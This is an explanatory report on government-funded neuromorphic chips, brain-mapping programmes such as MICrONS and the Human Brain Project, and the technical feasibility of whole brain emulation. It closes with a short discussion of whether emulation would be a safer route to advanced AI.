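The brain-sized machine would contain about 390 billion neurons, more than four times as many as a human brain, because each TrueNorth neuron has so few synapses. It would also need nearly 170 square metres of silicon, compared with one square metre at the density DARPA had asked for.

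### Why the count isn't enough

When Modha presented TrueNorth, he wrote, "Let's be clear: we have not built the brain, or any brain here," and the same would be true of a machine with 390,000 of the chips.

One reason is that TrueNorth cannot learn. Its synapses stay as the programmer sets them, and Modha described learning on the chip as something for a future generation. A brain changes its synapses all the time, and neuroscientists know only some of the rules it follows. HRL Laboratories' *HRL to Develop Neuromorphic Chip for Intelligent Machines in DARPA’s SyNAPSE Programs* describes the company's goal as machines that learn from changes around them. In 2014 HRL flew a small drone carrying a chip that could learn. The chip adjusted its connections as it encountered new rooms, but it had only 576 neurons.

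The machine would also need a wiring plan that specified which neurons to connect and how strongly, for 10^14 synapses. No such map of a human brain exists, and random connections would produce many spikes but no useful behaviour. Even a complete map might not be enough, because TrueNorth's neurons leave out the branches and chemical signals whose absence Markram complained about. Nobody yet knows how many of those details a brain needs in order to see or reason.

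### Who else paid, and who bought

IBM's research division agreed, without DARPA's prompting, to fund a project on "cognitive computing" in March 2006, two years before the agency's call. By November 2007 Modha's group had presented its rat-scale simulation. DARPA's money made a much larger effort possible, with more than 200 collaborators at IBM, universities, a start-up and two Energy Department laboratories. Modha was thanking his sponsor when he called the agency's "mandate, metrics, and investment" vital, but the chip's million neurons do reflect DARPA's influence.

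IBM had no guaranteed demand for TrueNorth. It was still looking for customers when it announced the chip, and the early buyers were mostly government laboratories. Lawrence Livermore paid $1 million in 2016 for a sixteen-chip system, a tiny order for a chip company.

SyNAPSE was largely open. DARPA published its call for proposals and its targets, and IBM described the TrueNorth chip in *Science*. Chinese laboratories have also built neuromorphic machines, but a similar design isn't evidence that SyNAPSE prompted this work. European researchers were already working on brain-like hardware before TrueNorth appeared.

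### NorthPole, Hala Point and SpiNNaker2

IBM abandoned spikes in its next major chip, NorthPole (2023). The chip runs ordinary neural networks with low-precision numbers and keeps all the memory they need beside its computing circuits. The Pentagon helped pay for it. On a standard image-recognition test, IBM found it 25 times as energy-efficient as a graphics processor made with similar manufacturing technology.

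In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on sixteen NorthPole cards, which produced each token, or word fragment, in under a millisecond. IBM reported that this was 47 times as fast as the most energy-efficient graphics processor in its comparison, and 73 times as energy-efficient as a different processor, the fastest one. In late 2025 IBM described a larger system that has 288 cards in one rack and uses 30 kilowatts. It can run either a single model with 70 billion parameters or three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model for 28 users at once, with 2.8 milliseconds between tokens.

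Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy lab that works on nuclear weapons, still uses spiking hardware for research. In 2024 Intel installed Hala Point there, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Unlike TrueNorth, Loihi 2 can change its synapses as it runs. Hala Point uses up to 2.6 kilowatts, so reaching 10^14 synapses would take about 780 of these machines and 2 megawatts. That is five times the power of Modha's planned racks, partly because Intel's neurons and synapses are more flexible. In 2025 Sandia added a SpiNNaker2 system from the German company SpiNNcloud. The system simulates 150 to 180 million neurons in software on many small processors.

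### Against graphics processors

No company is known to have trained a frontier model on neuromorphic hardware. Training works by calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the model's error, then adjusting billions of parameters to reduce it. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change usually has no effect, and researchers have to substitute a smoother function. Training also requires memory for all the intermediate results. Graphics processors and similar chips such as Google's TPUs handle training well, and two decades of software exists for them. TrueNorth and NorthPole can only run networks trained on other hardware.

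Conventional chips have also improved greatly. TrueNorth performs 46 billion synaptic operations a second per watt, while Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor from 2022, performs about 1.4 trillion FLOP a second per watt. All 390,000 TrueNorth chips together would perform around 10^15 synaptic operations a second, and one H100 can perform roughly the same number of FLOP a second. The two units aren't equivalent, since a synaptic operation is only a small addition and a spiking chip skips many steps that a graphics processor carries out. An H100 also couldn't store 10^14 synapses. But the comparison shows how little arithmetic a brain-sized number of synapses requires when most of them are idle.

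The obstacle to running frontier models is memory. The 288 NorthPole cards together hold about 65 gigabytes, less than the 80 gigabytes attached to a single H100. They hold so little because the design keeps memory beside the computing circuits, which is fast and saves energy but takes up expensive space on the chip. Frontier models are too large for such a rack, and splitting them across many racks would bring back some of the data traffic that the design avoids.

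Defenders of neuromorphic hardware can fairly argue that comparisons with graphics processors are biased, because companies choose models that suit the chips they already have. A model that kept most of its neurons inactive might run far better on a spiking machine. DARPA's original case was that brains save power by using only a little of their hardware at a time. This argument is already persuasive for a sensor or drone that must watch for rare events on a small battery. For a data centre, somebody still has to produce a sparse model as capable as a frontier model, and then show that the whole system uses less energy for the same work.

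## MICrONS: an intelligence agency maps a piece of mouse brain

IBM's TrueNorth chip, built under SyNAPSE, imitated some of the brain's hardware but couldn't learn. In January 2015, five months after IBM unveiled the chip, IARPA called for proposals to discover how the brain learns and turn its methods into software. The programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes what the animal sees. When the main results appeared in April 2025, the map was the largest and most detailed wiring diagram of mammalian brain tissue yet made, but the programme's effect on AI has been much smaller.

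### What the agency wanted

Intelligence agencies collect more data than they can analyse in a reasonable time, according to Harvard Gazette's *$28M challenge to figure out why brains are so good at learning* (2016). Software could sort some of it, but the image-recognition networks of the day often needed thousands of labelled examples, where people can often manage with a handful, and did badly when an object was partly hidden. IARPA's *MICrONS* says the programme aimed to close this gap between human analysts and automated pattern recognition. Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme at its start, wanted software that could see one cyberattack and recognise the next, even if it looked different.

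In Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, Vogelstein gave his reasons for studying real brain tissue. Artificial neural networks borrow the brain's rough layout, but engineers had mostly found the details by trial and error. Turning a theory of learning into working code involves millions of choices, and most combinations work poorly. He hoped that measurements from a brain would narrow the choices.

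Even supporters of the project doubted this step. The mathematician David Mumford praised the plan to collect the data but was "a little more skeptical" about transferring the results to artificial networks. Carnegie Mellon University had just won one of the contracts when its dean of computer science, Andrew Moore, said that extracting the brain's learning algorithms "might be the most uncertain part of this project" (quoted in Spice, 2016, *Carnegie Mellon Joins IARPA Project To Reverse-Engineer Brain Algorithms*).

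### Teams, phases and money

IARPA divided the work into three technical areas, which Intelligence Community News' *IARPA is soliciting proposals for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) research* lists:

- theory, recordings of neurons at work, and machine learning;
- images of the same tissue's anatomy;
- reconstruction of the circuits from those images, with databases that link them to the recordings.

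The programme was to last five years, in three phases. Each would end with a harder machine-learning test, from judging how similar two things are to recognising something despite changes in its appearance. The teams would use the results of each round of experiments to improve their algorithms, then use the algorithms' failures to choose new experiments. In the second phase, they had to image a cubic millimetre of brain tissue. In the third, they also had to show that their algorithm worked on abstract, non-sensory data, according to IARPA's answers to bidders.

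Three teams won six contracts. The values below come from Harvard Gazette, Spice, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *A consortium to map the brain is launched* and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle.

| Team | Announced awards | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | More than $28 million | Record rats as they learn to recognise objects, then image the tissue with electron microscopes |
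| Carnegie Mellon and the Wyss Institute | $12 million and $21 million | Record mice, then trace connections by giving each neuron a DNA "barcode" |
| Baylor College of Medicine, Allen Institute and Princeton | $18.7 million for the Allen Institute | Record mice, then image the tissue with electron microscopes |

These awards add up to about $80 million. IARPA had announced $100 million for the programme, which would leave about $20 million for Baylor, Princeton and any other costs. All of these figures date from the start of the programme and may differ from what IARPA eventually paid. By December 2020, IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* no longer listed Carnegie Mellon or the Wyss Institute among the contractors. A fact sheet that IARPA revised in January 2022 also omits Harvard. The remaining team produced the famous map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

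### From a living mouse to a wiring diagram

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something impossible to ask for. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe how the team produced what they call a first draft of it:

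1. Record. Baylor researchers used mice whose neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when a neuron fires. They operated on 31 mice and eventually chose one. In March 2018 it stood or walked on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports videos and computer-generated scenes. A microscope scanned its cortex in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes.
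2. Slice. Baylor shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where a machine cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it before it ruined several slices in a row.
3. Photograph. Five automated electron microscopes worked for about six months and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of images.
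4. Reconstruct. At Princeton, neural networks lined up the images and corrected for cracks and folds. Another network estimated whether neighbouring points belonged to the same cell, and software joined the points into three-dimensional shapes. Further networks found the synapses and identified the cells on either side.
5. Proofread. The software sometimes merged two cells or broke one into pieces. People and error-correcting programs had made more than a million edits by September 2024.
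6. Match. Experts found about 2,900 landmarks, such as cell bodies and forks in blood vessels, that were visible in both the recordings and the electron microscope images. They used these to align the two datasets, then matched 15,439 neurons by hand.

The software found 524 million synapses. The researchers checked it against 8,611 synapses that people had marked. About 96 percent of its detections were real, and it had found 89 percent of the real synapses. If these rates hold throughout the tissue, the true number is about 565 million.

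Axons, the thin fibres that carry a neuron's output, are much harder to trace. Only 1,433 neurons have proofread axons, and proofreaders have traced some of these further than others. A long axon can need 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make about 500 axon extensions a week. At that pace, the roughly 82,600 other neurons that the software has separated would take one person between 300 and 3,000 years. The map contains a dense record of cells and synapses, but for most neurons it doesn't yet reliably show where their signals go.

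### Why the neuron counts differ

News reports give figures from 75,000 to 200,000 for the number of "neurons" in the same piece of mouse brain. Most of these figures are correct, but they are counts of different things.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| More than 200,000 | All the cells, including support cells that are not neurons |
| 120,000 | Neurons in the whole imaged volume, as announced in 2021 |
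| 84,035 | Neurons that the team had separated from their neighbours by the 2025 paper |
| 82,247 | Neuronal nuclei that software found in the larger of two subvolumes |
| 75,909 | Excitatory neurons whose activity the microscope recorded (an estimate) |
| 15,439 | Neurons that experts matched by hand between the recordings and the wiring |

The data is split into subvolumes because the team had to change the knife partway through the slicing. The larger subvolume contains 65 percent of the slices, and all the proofreading took place there. Dividing its 82,247 neurons by 0.65 gives about 127,000 for the whole block, close to the 120,000 in GeekWire's report on the 2021 release. The 84,035 separated neurons therefore seem to come from the larger subvolume too.

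The count of 75,909 leaves out inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, because only excitatory neurons carried the glowing protein. In 2016, the teams planned to record 100,000 neurons, the same number IARPA gives, so its figure may be the old target.

### Neurons with similar tastes connect

The main finding about the wiring comes from *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had shown that excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex are more likely to connect if they respond to similar things. But those studies mostly covered a single layer, and the rule might not have held over longer distances.

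Ding and colleagues studied 148 neurons whose axons people had proofread, and 4,811 neurons that received their signals. For comparison, they used neurons whose dendrites (the branches that receive signals) came within 5 micrometres of the same axon but formed no synapse with it. This controlled for distance, since similar neurons might connect simply because they are close together. The connected pairs still responded more alike than the pairs that only came close, both within and between the layers and areas of the cortex. At this scale, similarity in the kind of image two neurons preferred predicted whether they connected, but similarity in the part of the visual field they responded to did not, beyond what closeness already explained.

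They also trained artificial networks with feedback connections on a simple classification task. The networks developed the same tendency without any data from a mouse, and breaking connections between similar units hurt their performance more than breaking random ones. This suggests that the wiring rule helps with learning or perception, but the finding is less useful to AI engineers because ordinary training had already produced the rule.

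Other papers used the dataset to distinguish types of neuron by their shape and connections, and found that many types connect selectively to other neurons. All the anatomy comes from one male mouse. Neurons of a given type behave much the same in every fly, so many laboratories can use one map. In a mouse, neurons of a single type respond to many different things, so the team needed both activity and wiring from the same animal.

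### A digital twin of the visual cortex

Researchers also used the recordings to build a model that predicts how the mouse's neurons would respond to videos the mouse never saw. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, first trained a shared network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight other mice. They then froze this network and fitted only small additional parts to each new mouse. These parts account for where the mouse is looking, how alert it is and which stimuli each of its neurons responds to most strongly.

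To score the model, the researchers divided *r*, the correlation between its predictions and the recorded activity, by *r*max, their estimate of the correlation a perfect model could reach. Even a perfect model's correlation would be below 1, because neurons respond a little differently each time to the same stimulus. If *r* is 0.3 and *r*max is 0.4, for example, the score is 0.75.

Wang and colleagues tested the approach on four new mice, using natural videos they had kept out of the training data. With the shared network, less than 30 minutes of recordings from each mouse was enough for a median score above 0.65. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The shared network also did better on still photographs, moving dots and artificial noise patterns, none of which had appeared in training. For the MICrONS mouse, whose recordings were shorter, median scores rose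 from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76.

The model had no anatomical data, but what it learned about each neuron helped predict which of four visual areas the neuron was in (68 percent correct, against 25 percent by chance) and which of 11 cell types it belonged to (32 percent correct, against 9 percent by chance).

These are good results for a model of activity, but the "digital twin" is far from an emulation of the mouse's visual cortex. It learned to match the neurons' outputs but doesn't simulate their synapses. It also covers only an animal with its head held still, passively watching a screen.

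### Did the map improve machine learning?

The clearest algorithm to come out of the programme appeared in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), which acknowledges an IARPA contract as its main support. The researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded thousands of neurons. Individual responses were very noisy, so the researchers trained a model to predict them and used its cleaner predictions to calculate how similarly the neurons responded to each pair of photographs.

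They then trained an image classifier to do two things at once:

L = L_task + αL_similarity

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the classifier if it represents two photographs as more or less alike than the mouse's neurons did. The number α sets the weight of the second penalty. The resulting network correctly classified about 50 percent of small pictures with the most random noise, compared with about 20 percent for an ordinary network. It was also harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. On one standard measure, the smallest change that typically fooled it rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034. The best defence designed against such changes reached 0.029, but it took more computing to train and did worse against other kinds of change.

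Li and colleagues said that they didn't know which features of the mouse's responses had helped. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found a likely answer. The similarities from the mouse model had a correlation of 0.83 with a simple comparison of the photographs' pixels. They replaced the mouse data with a rule that treats two photographs as alike if their pixels are similar enough, as opposites if one resembles a negative of the other, and otherwise as unrelated. The rule worked as well as the mouse data in their main tests, though neither helped against an attack called SimBA.

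Attias and colleagues see this as a success for brain-inspired methods, because research on mice led to a technique that now works without them. That is fair to Li's team, which had the idea. But Li's method never used a wiring diagram, and engineers who want its benefit no longer need neural recordings either.

Other groups have trained image models on brain recordings, including recordings from monkeys in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021). According to the review of earlier work in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), it was still unclear whether such methods brought significant gains on complex natural images.

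IARPA goes further, claiming that in mid-2019 MICrONS showed for the first time, at least in principle, that an algorithm based on neuroscience could beat the best existing methods. The agency doesn't name the algorithm or the test. Li's method fits the date, but Li and colleagues reported that a specialised defence was much better on one measure. IARPA makes a narrower claim about the end of the programme, saying that the teams delivered algorithms with "improved robustness to noise" on difficult visual scenes. That is plausible, but the original goal was human-like performance from very few examples, and IARPA doesn't claim that the teams reached it.

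John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is more optimistic. In the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, he asks whether studying how the brain learns can improve AI and says the answer is now "closer to 'yes.'" However, NIH helped pay for the work. Ngai expects it to inform AI models in future, but he names no AI system that it has improved.

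No company is known to have used MICrONS data or algorithms in a frontier model. Language models learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples, which was one of IARPA's goals, but they did so by training on enormous amounts of text. The programme had planned to build algorithms from the wiring, find their weaknesses and go back for more data. There was little chance to do this, because the team recorded its mouse in 2018 and released the full map in 2021, at the end of the programme's five years. Someone may still learn something important from the map, since proofreading continues and the earliest artificial neural networks also took decades to become useful.

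AI has clearly helped the mapping more than the mapping has helped AI. Neural networks aligned the images, traced the cells and sorted them into types. In 2016 Jeff Lichtman, a neuroscientist on the Harvard team, said that colouring in all the cells of a cubic millimetre by hand would take a lifetime, even with the whole world helping. The MICrONS software found about 500 million synapses, compared with a thousand mapped by hand in an earlier study of the mouse visual cortex. The digital twin also uses designs from mainstream AI, including a version of the transformer, which underlies today's language models.

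### Why a spy agency gave the data away

IARPA planned from the beginning to publish the data so that other scientists could contribute ideas. Data on a mouse's visual cortex reveals nothing about an agency's sources or targets, and the years of proofreading still to do are a strong reason to let outsiders help. The agency also didn't require bidders to have US citizenship or residency to receive funding (IARPA, 2015), and researchers in Germany and Greece worked on the project.

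In its public descriptions of MICrONS, IARPA justified the programme by its analysts' needs and did not present it as a response to a foreign rival. Scientists in a rival country can now download the data on the same terms as anyone else. Amazon and Google host the data, and the tools for exploring it are free.

Brain researchers have made the most use of MICrONS. The project's reconstruction software helped produce the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, and other scientists used MICrONS tools on a small piece of human brain tissue. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which tested the programme's results for IARPA, says it has since brought its computing and machine-learning expertise to NIH's brain-mapping projects. NIH also funds a service that proofreads particular neurons at researchers' request. Its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, which grew out of MICrONS, aims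 to map an entire mouse brain, about 500 times the volume of the original sample.

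## The Human Brain Project and state money for brain emulation

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project (HBP) and a graphene project as its two ten-year research "flagships", which were meant to strengthen European industry. The HBP was based on the idea that scientists could simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. This was more ambitious than IARPA's project, which paid for a map of mouse cortex so that engineers could use the brain's methods.

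Henry Markram, the Lausanne neuroscientist who had called IBM's cat-scale simulation a hoax, led the project. In a 2009 talk he had said his team could build a human brain within ten years. The project's official aims were more modest and included tools and infrastructure for studying the brain and its diseases, plus smaller projects in basic and clinical neuroscience, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. But the simulated brain made the project famous, so critics and supporters later judged it against different promises.

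### €1 billion promised, €607 million received

The famous €1 billion was a target for ten years of spending, and no legislature had approved the whole sum. The project eventually received €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. The total, given in the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, includes contributions from participating institutions, which made up most of the other €201 million. The EU released its share over four phases, and laboratories competed for grants in each one. This gave the Commission several chances to change the project's direction.

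In spring 2014 the Human Brain Project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains perceive, remember and decide, from the core of their next plan. On 7 July more than 150 scientists sent the European Commission an open letter, and hundreds more later signed it. They complained that the plan was too narrow and that a few people controlled both the science and the money. They asked for an independent review and threatened a boycott. Many also thought that neuroscientists didn't yet know what a simulated brain should contain, so building a large one would answer very few questions.

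In March 2015, a mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, largely agreed with the critics. The project's board had already dissolved the three-man executive that included Markram. Katrin Amunts, who maps human brains at Jülich, became scientific director in 2016. Under her, the project focused on brain atlases, shared data and computing services, and simulating a complete brain was no longer its central goal.

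### Blue Brain's block of rat cortex

Markram also ran the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, mostly with Swiss government money. The project lasted from 2005 to 2024. Its best-known result, published in 2015, was a simulation of about 0.3 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with 31,000 neurons and around 37 million synapses.

No wiring diagram of that tissue existed, so the team had to infer one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the method as Blue Brain used it in a later model:

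1. The software placed cell bodies of 60 types at the densities that experimenters had measured.
2. It gave each cell a branching shape, copied from reconstructions of real neurons.
3. Where one neuron's axon passed close enough to another's dendrite, it created a possible synapse. It then deleted many of these until their density matched experiments.
4. The researchers adjusted each cell's ion channels, the pores that carry its electrical currents, until it fired like neurons in laboratory recordings.

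That later model, from 2024, had 4.2 million neurons, one for every 20,000 in a human brain, and 14.2 billion synapses. It reproduced several laboratory results, including the effects of silencing particular neurons with light.

The third step is the weakest. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that it produces a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense", without showing which neurons really connect. MICrONS has since strengthened his objection by showing that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, which a rule based on closeness would miss. Many different combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so matching the brain's activity doesn't solve the problem.

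### What the Human Brain Project left behind

By September 2023 the project had produced 3,137 publications, 2,252 of them journal articles, and involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions. Its main lasting product is EBRAINS, an online platform with a human brain atlas, datasets and simulation software. The project also paid for neuromorphic computers, including the SpiNNaker machine in Manchester. Sandia now uses that machine's successor. Other teams in the project built computer models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons plan operations.

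EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* quotes an official ten-year assessment that the project had "a transformative impact" on several fields. EBRAINS had an interest in picking a flattering passage, but the atlas, the platform and the machines do exist. The European Commission lists medical advances first on its results page, such as nerve stimulation that helps paralysed patients walk. It also claims benefits for AI, though these are hard to find in frontier models.

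The United States announced its BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, about nine weeks after the Commission chose the HBP, and many commentators described a race. The timing is weak evidence of a race, because American scientists had been developing their proposal since a workshop in 2011. Europe's plan may still have helped them win support, as Japan's plan had helped DARPA. China's brain project came later. Secrecy played almost no part, since the HBP published its results and EU research rules limited most of its funding to civilian uses.

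### What an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, treated copying a brain as an engineering problem. If researchers could scan the parts, work out how each one behaves and run the result on a computer, they might not need a theory of thought. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10^18 FLOP a second with simple spiking neurons, and 10^22 with neurons that have realistic branches and electrical currents.

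Zanichelli and colleagues borrow their distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

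| Step | What it must supply | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Every neuron and synapse | Complete for a roundworm and an adult fruit fly; about 1 mm³ each for mouse and human |
| Interpretation | How strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds | No reliable method for working this out from structure alone |
| Simulation | Enough compute, memory and data links | An insect's nervous system fits on one graphics processor; human-sized networks run far slower than real time |
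| Validation | Proof that the model works as the original does | No agreed tests |

Interpretation and validation both depend on recordings from living brains, which lag far behind the scans. Nobody has recorded 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons, and they are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, the record is a million neurons, just over 1 percent of the brain, at two images a second. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes cannot resolve individual cells much deeper than about a millimetre. In people, surgeons have recorded around 100 neurons at a time with a single probe.

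### The worm and the fly

The best models of the roundworm *C. elegans* so far reproduce only a few behaviours, such as crawling and zigzagging towards food, even though the worm has only 300 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. One reason is that wiring doesn't fully determine where signals go. When researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured the effect on others, across more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often differed from what the diagram predicted. Neurons also release chemicals that travel outside synapses, which the diagram doesn't show.

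The fruit fly is a more encouraging example. The FlyWire project mapped a complete adult brain with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading the map took 33 person-years. In 2024, a team led by Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, turned most of it into a working model. The model's neurons work much like TrueNorth's. The strength of each connection depends on the number of synapses in the map, and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron depends on which chemical the first neuron is predicted to release.

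The team had to fit only one number, a scale factor for all the synapses. They set it so that strongly activating the fly's sugar sensors drove a motor neuron for feeding at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They made 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, such as which neurons would respond to a taste or which ones the fly needed for a behaviour, and 91 percent matched experimental results.

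This model is the best evidence that a wiring diagram can predict how a brain works, but it is still a long way from an emulated fly. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. It also leaves out most chemical signalling, and the team tested it mainly on two circuits that biologists already understood well.

### Human-sized simulations

In 2021 Tadashi Yamazaki's group in Japan simulated a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. The cerebellum helps coordinate movement and has more neurons than any other part of the brain. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time on the K computer, a state supercomputer. Wenlian Lu and colleagues later simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a whole human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. Their simulation used about 14,000 graphics processors and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

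Lu's team took the wiring for its model from brain scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres wide. A block that size holds roughly two million neurons, and the scans cannot show how any two of them connect. The team adjusted the model to match scans of a person doing a visual task, and the model's activity then correlated at 0.75 with the real signals across the cortex. But the neurons inside each block could be wired in many other ways and give a similar match.

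Researchers have more data on mice. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. It had almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but its builders also had to estimate most of the wiring.

Hardware has become a smaller obstacle than it was in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse simulation needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Multiplying by 86 billion gives a rough figure for a human brain:

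- at most 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP a second, which a few hundred H100 graphics processors could supply at their peak rate;
- 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, which would take 16,000 to 32,000 of them.

AI companies already run clusters of that size. The estimate is probably low, because human neurons tend to have more synapses and the processors would spend much of their time exchanging data. Finding out what to put in the memory is a harder problem than building the computer.

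### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

People often give 1.6 petabytes as the size of the MICrONS image data, which agrees with a calculation from the image resolution. Each pixel covers 4 by 4 nanometres of a slice 40 nanometres thick, or 640 cubic nanometres. A cubic millimetre therefore contains about 1.6 × 10^15 pixels, which take up 1.6 petabytes at one byte each. The microscopes' raw output was nearer two petabytes, probably because neighbouring photographs overlap. A human sample of about the same size produced 1.4 petabytes.

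Zanichelli and colleagues assume two bytes for each cube 10 nanometres wide, which comes to two petabytes per cubic millimetre. An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, and a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes.

| Tissue | Volume | At 1.6 petabytes per mm³ | At 2 petabytes per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1 mm³ | 1.6 petabytes | 2 petabytes |
| Mouse brain | 500 mm³ | 0.8 exabytes | 1 exabyte |
| Human brain | 1.2 million mm³ | 1.9 zettabytes | 2.4 zettabytes |

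Compression software can shrink such images by as much as 128 times without spoiling the reconstruction. That would reduce the data for a mouse brain to 6 to 8 petabytes and for a human brain to 15 to 19 exabytes.

Correcting the reconstruction is harder. The FlyWire team reported in 2021 that proofreading took 19 minutes per neuron. At that rate, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take about 11,000 person-years. Experts needed more than three and a half hours per neuron in the human sample, and at that rate a whole human brain would take 150 million person-years, so software will have to do nearly all the work. The newest programs make about a tenth as many of the main errors as earlier ones, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this brings the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre close to the cost of imaging it.

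The total cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These figures are optimistic for today's methods, since larval zebrafish neurons are much smaller than those of mammals. At current speeds, imaging a human brain within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes.

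### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS, the largest public programme for mapping a mammal's brain, began in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects*, some projects label neurons with DNA barcodes or image primate brains. The Allen Institute received about $6.1 million in the first year to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain.

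A Harvard-led team won $33 million to map a similar volume of the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. The team lost its federal money in 2025, when the Trump administration cut Harvard's grants. Ila Fiete, an MIT neuroscientist who worked on the project, told The Transmitter that the project was meant to show that "shortly we can scale up to the whole-mouse-brain level" (*Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*). Zanichelli and colleagues write that the technical work seemed to be continuing without NIH support.

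NIH is still seeking proposals in the field. Its reissued call for mapping technologies, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, has deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027 and describes a ten-year programme. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative* (2026), a February notice, also invites proposals that connect neuroscience and AI, but it sets aside no money for them, so applicants must compete through NIH's general calls.

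In Britain, the Wellcome Trust, a charitable foundation, commissioned a 2023 study of how to map a whole mouse brain and has long supported work on fly connectomes. The government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £69 million programme for more precise brain interfaces, but its purpose is to treat brain disorders. Private donors and companies fill some gaps in state funding. Google researchers work on the Harvard-led map, and the non-profit E11 Bio develops cheaper ways to trace neurons. The Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the 2025 report.

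No defence or intelligence agency has announced a programme to emulate a whole brain. DARPA and IARPA paid for chips, brain maps and algorithms that emulation might use, but they wanted low-power electronics and better pattern recognition. A classified programme is possible, but it would need scarce specialists. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

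### Would emulation be a safer route to advanced AI?

Some AI-safety researchers have wanted more money for emulation because a copied human would start with human motives. In a 2011 abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon argued that psychologists already know a good deal about people, so a project could choose whom to copy and design incentives for the copies. She also argued that many emulations, being software, could run at high speed and monitor later, less human AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her work with Carl Shulman, she added that emulation would not be a stable stopping point, because somebody would still build general AI afterwards.

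A central objection in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is that if emulation comes first, humanity faces the dangers of emulation and then those of AI. He also worried that before emulation succeeded, engineers might learn enough from the research to build a powerful machine that worked partly like a brain, without copying any person's values.

A 2011 workshop reached a similar conclusion, according to a report by Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser quoted in the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Participants gave only a 14 percent chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came before emulation. They still advised against speeding up emulation, because they expected it to bring superintelligence sooner. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledge many flaws in how they gathered these opinions, so the 14 percent figure reflects the beliefs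 of one small group.

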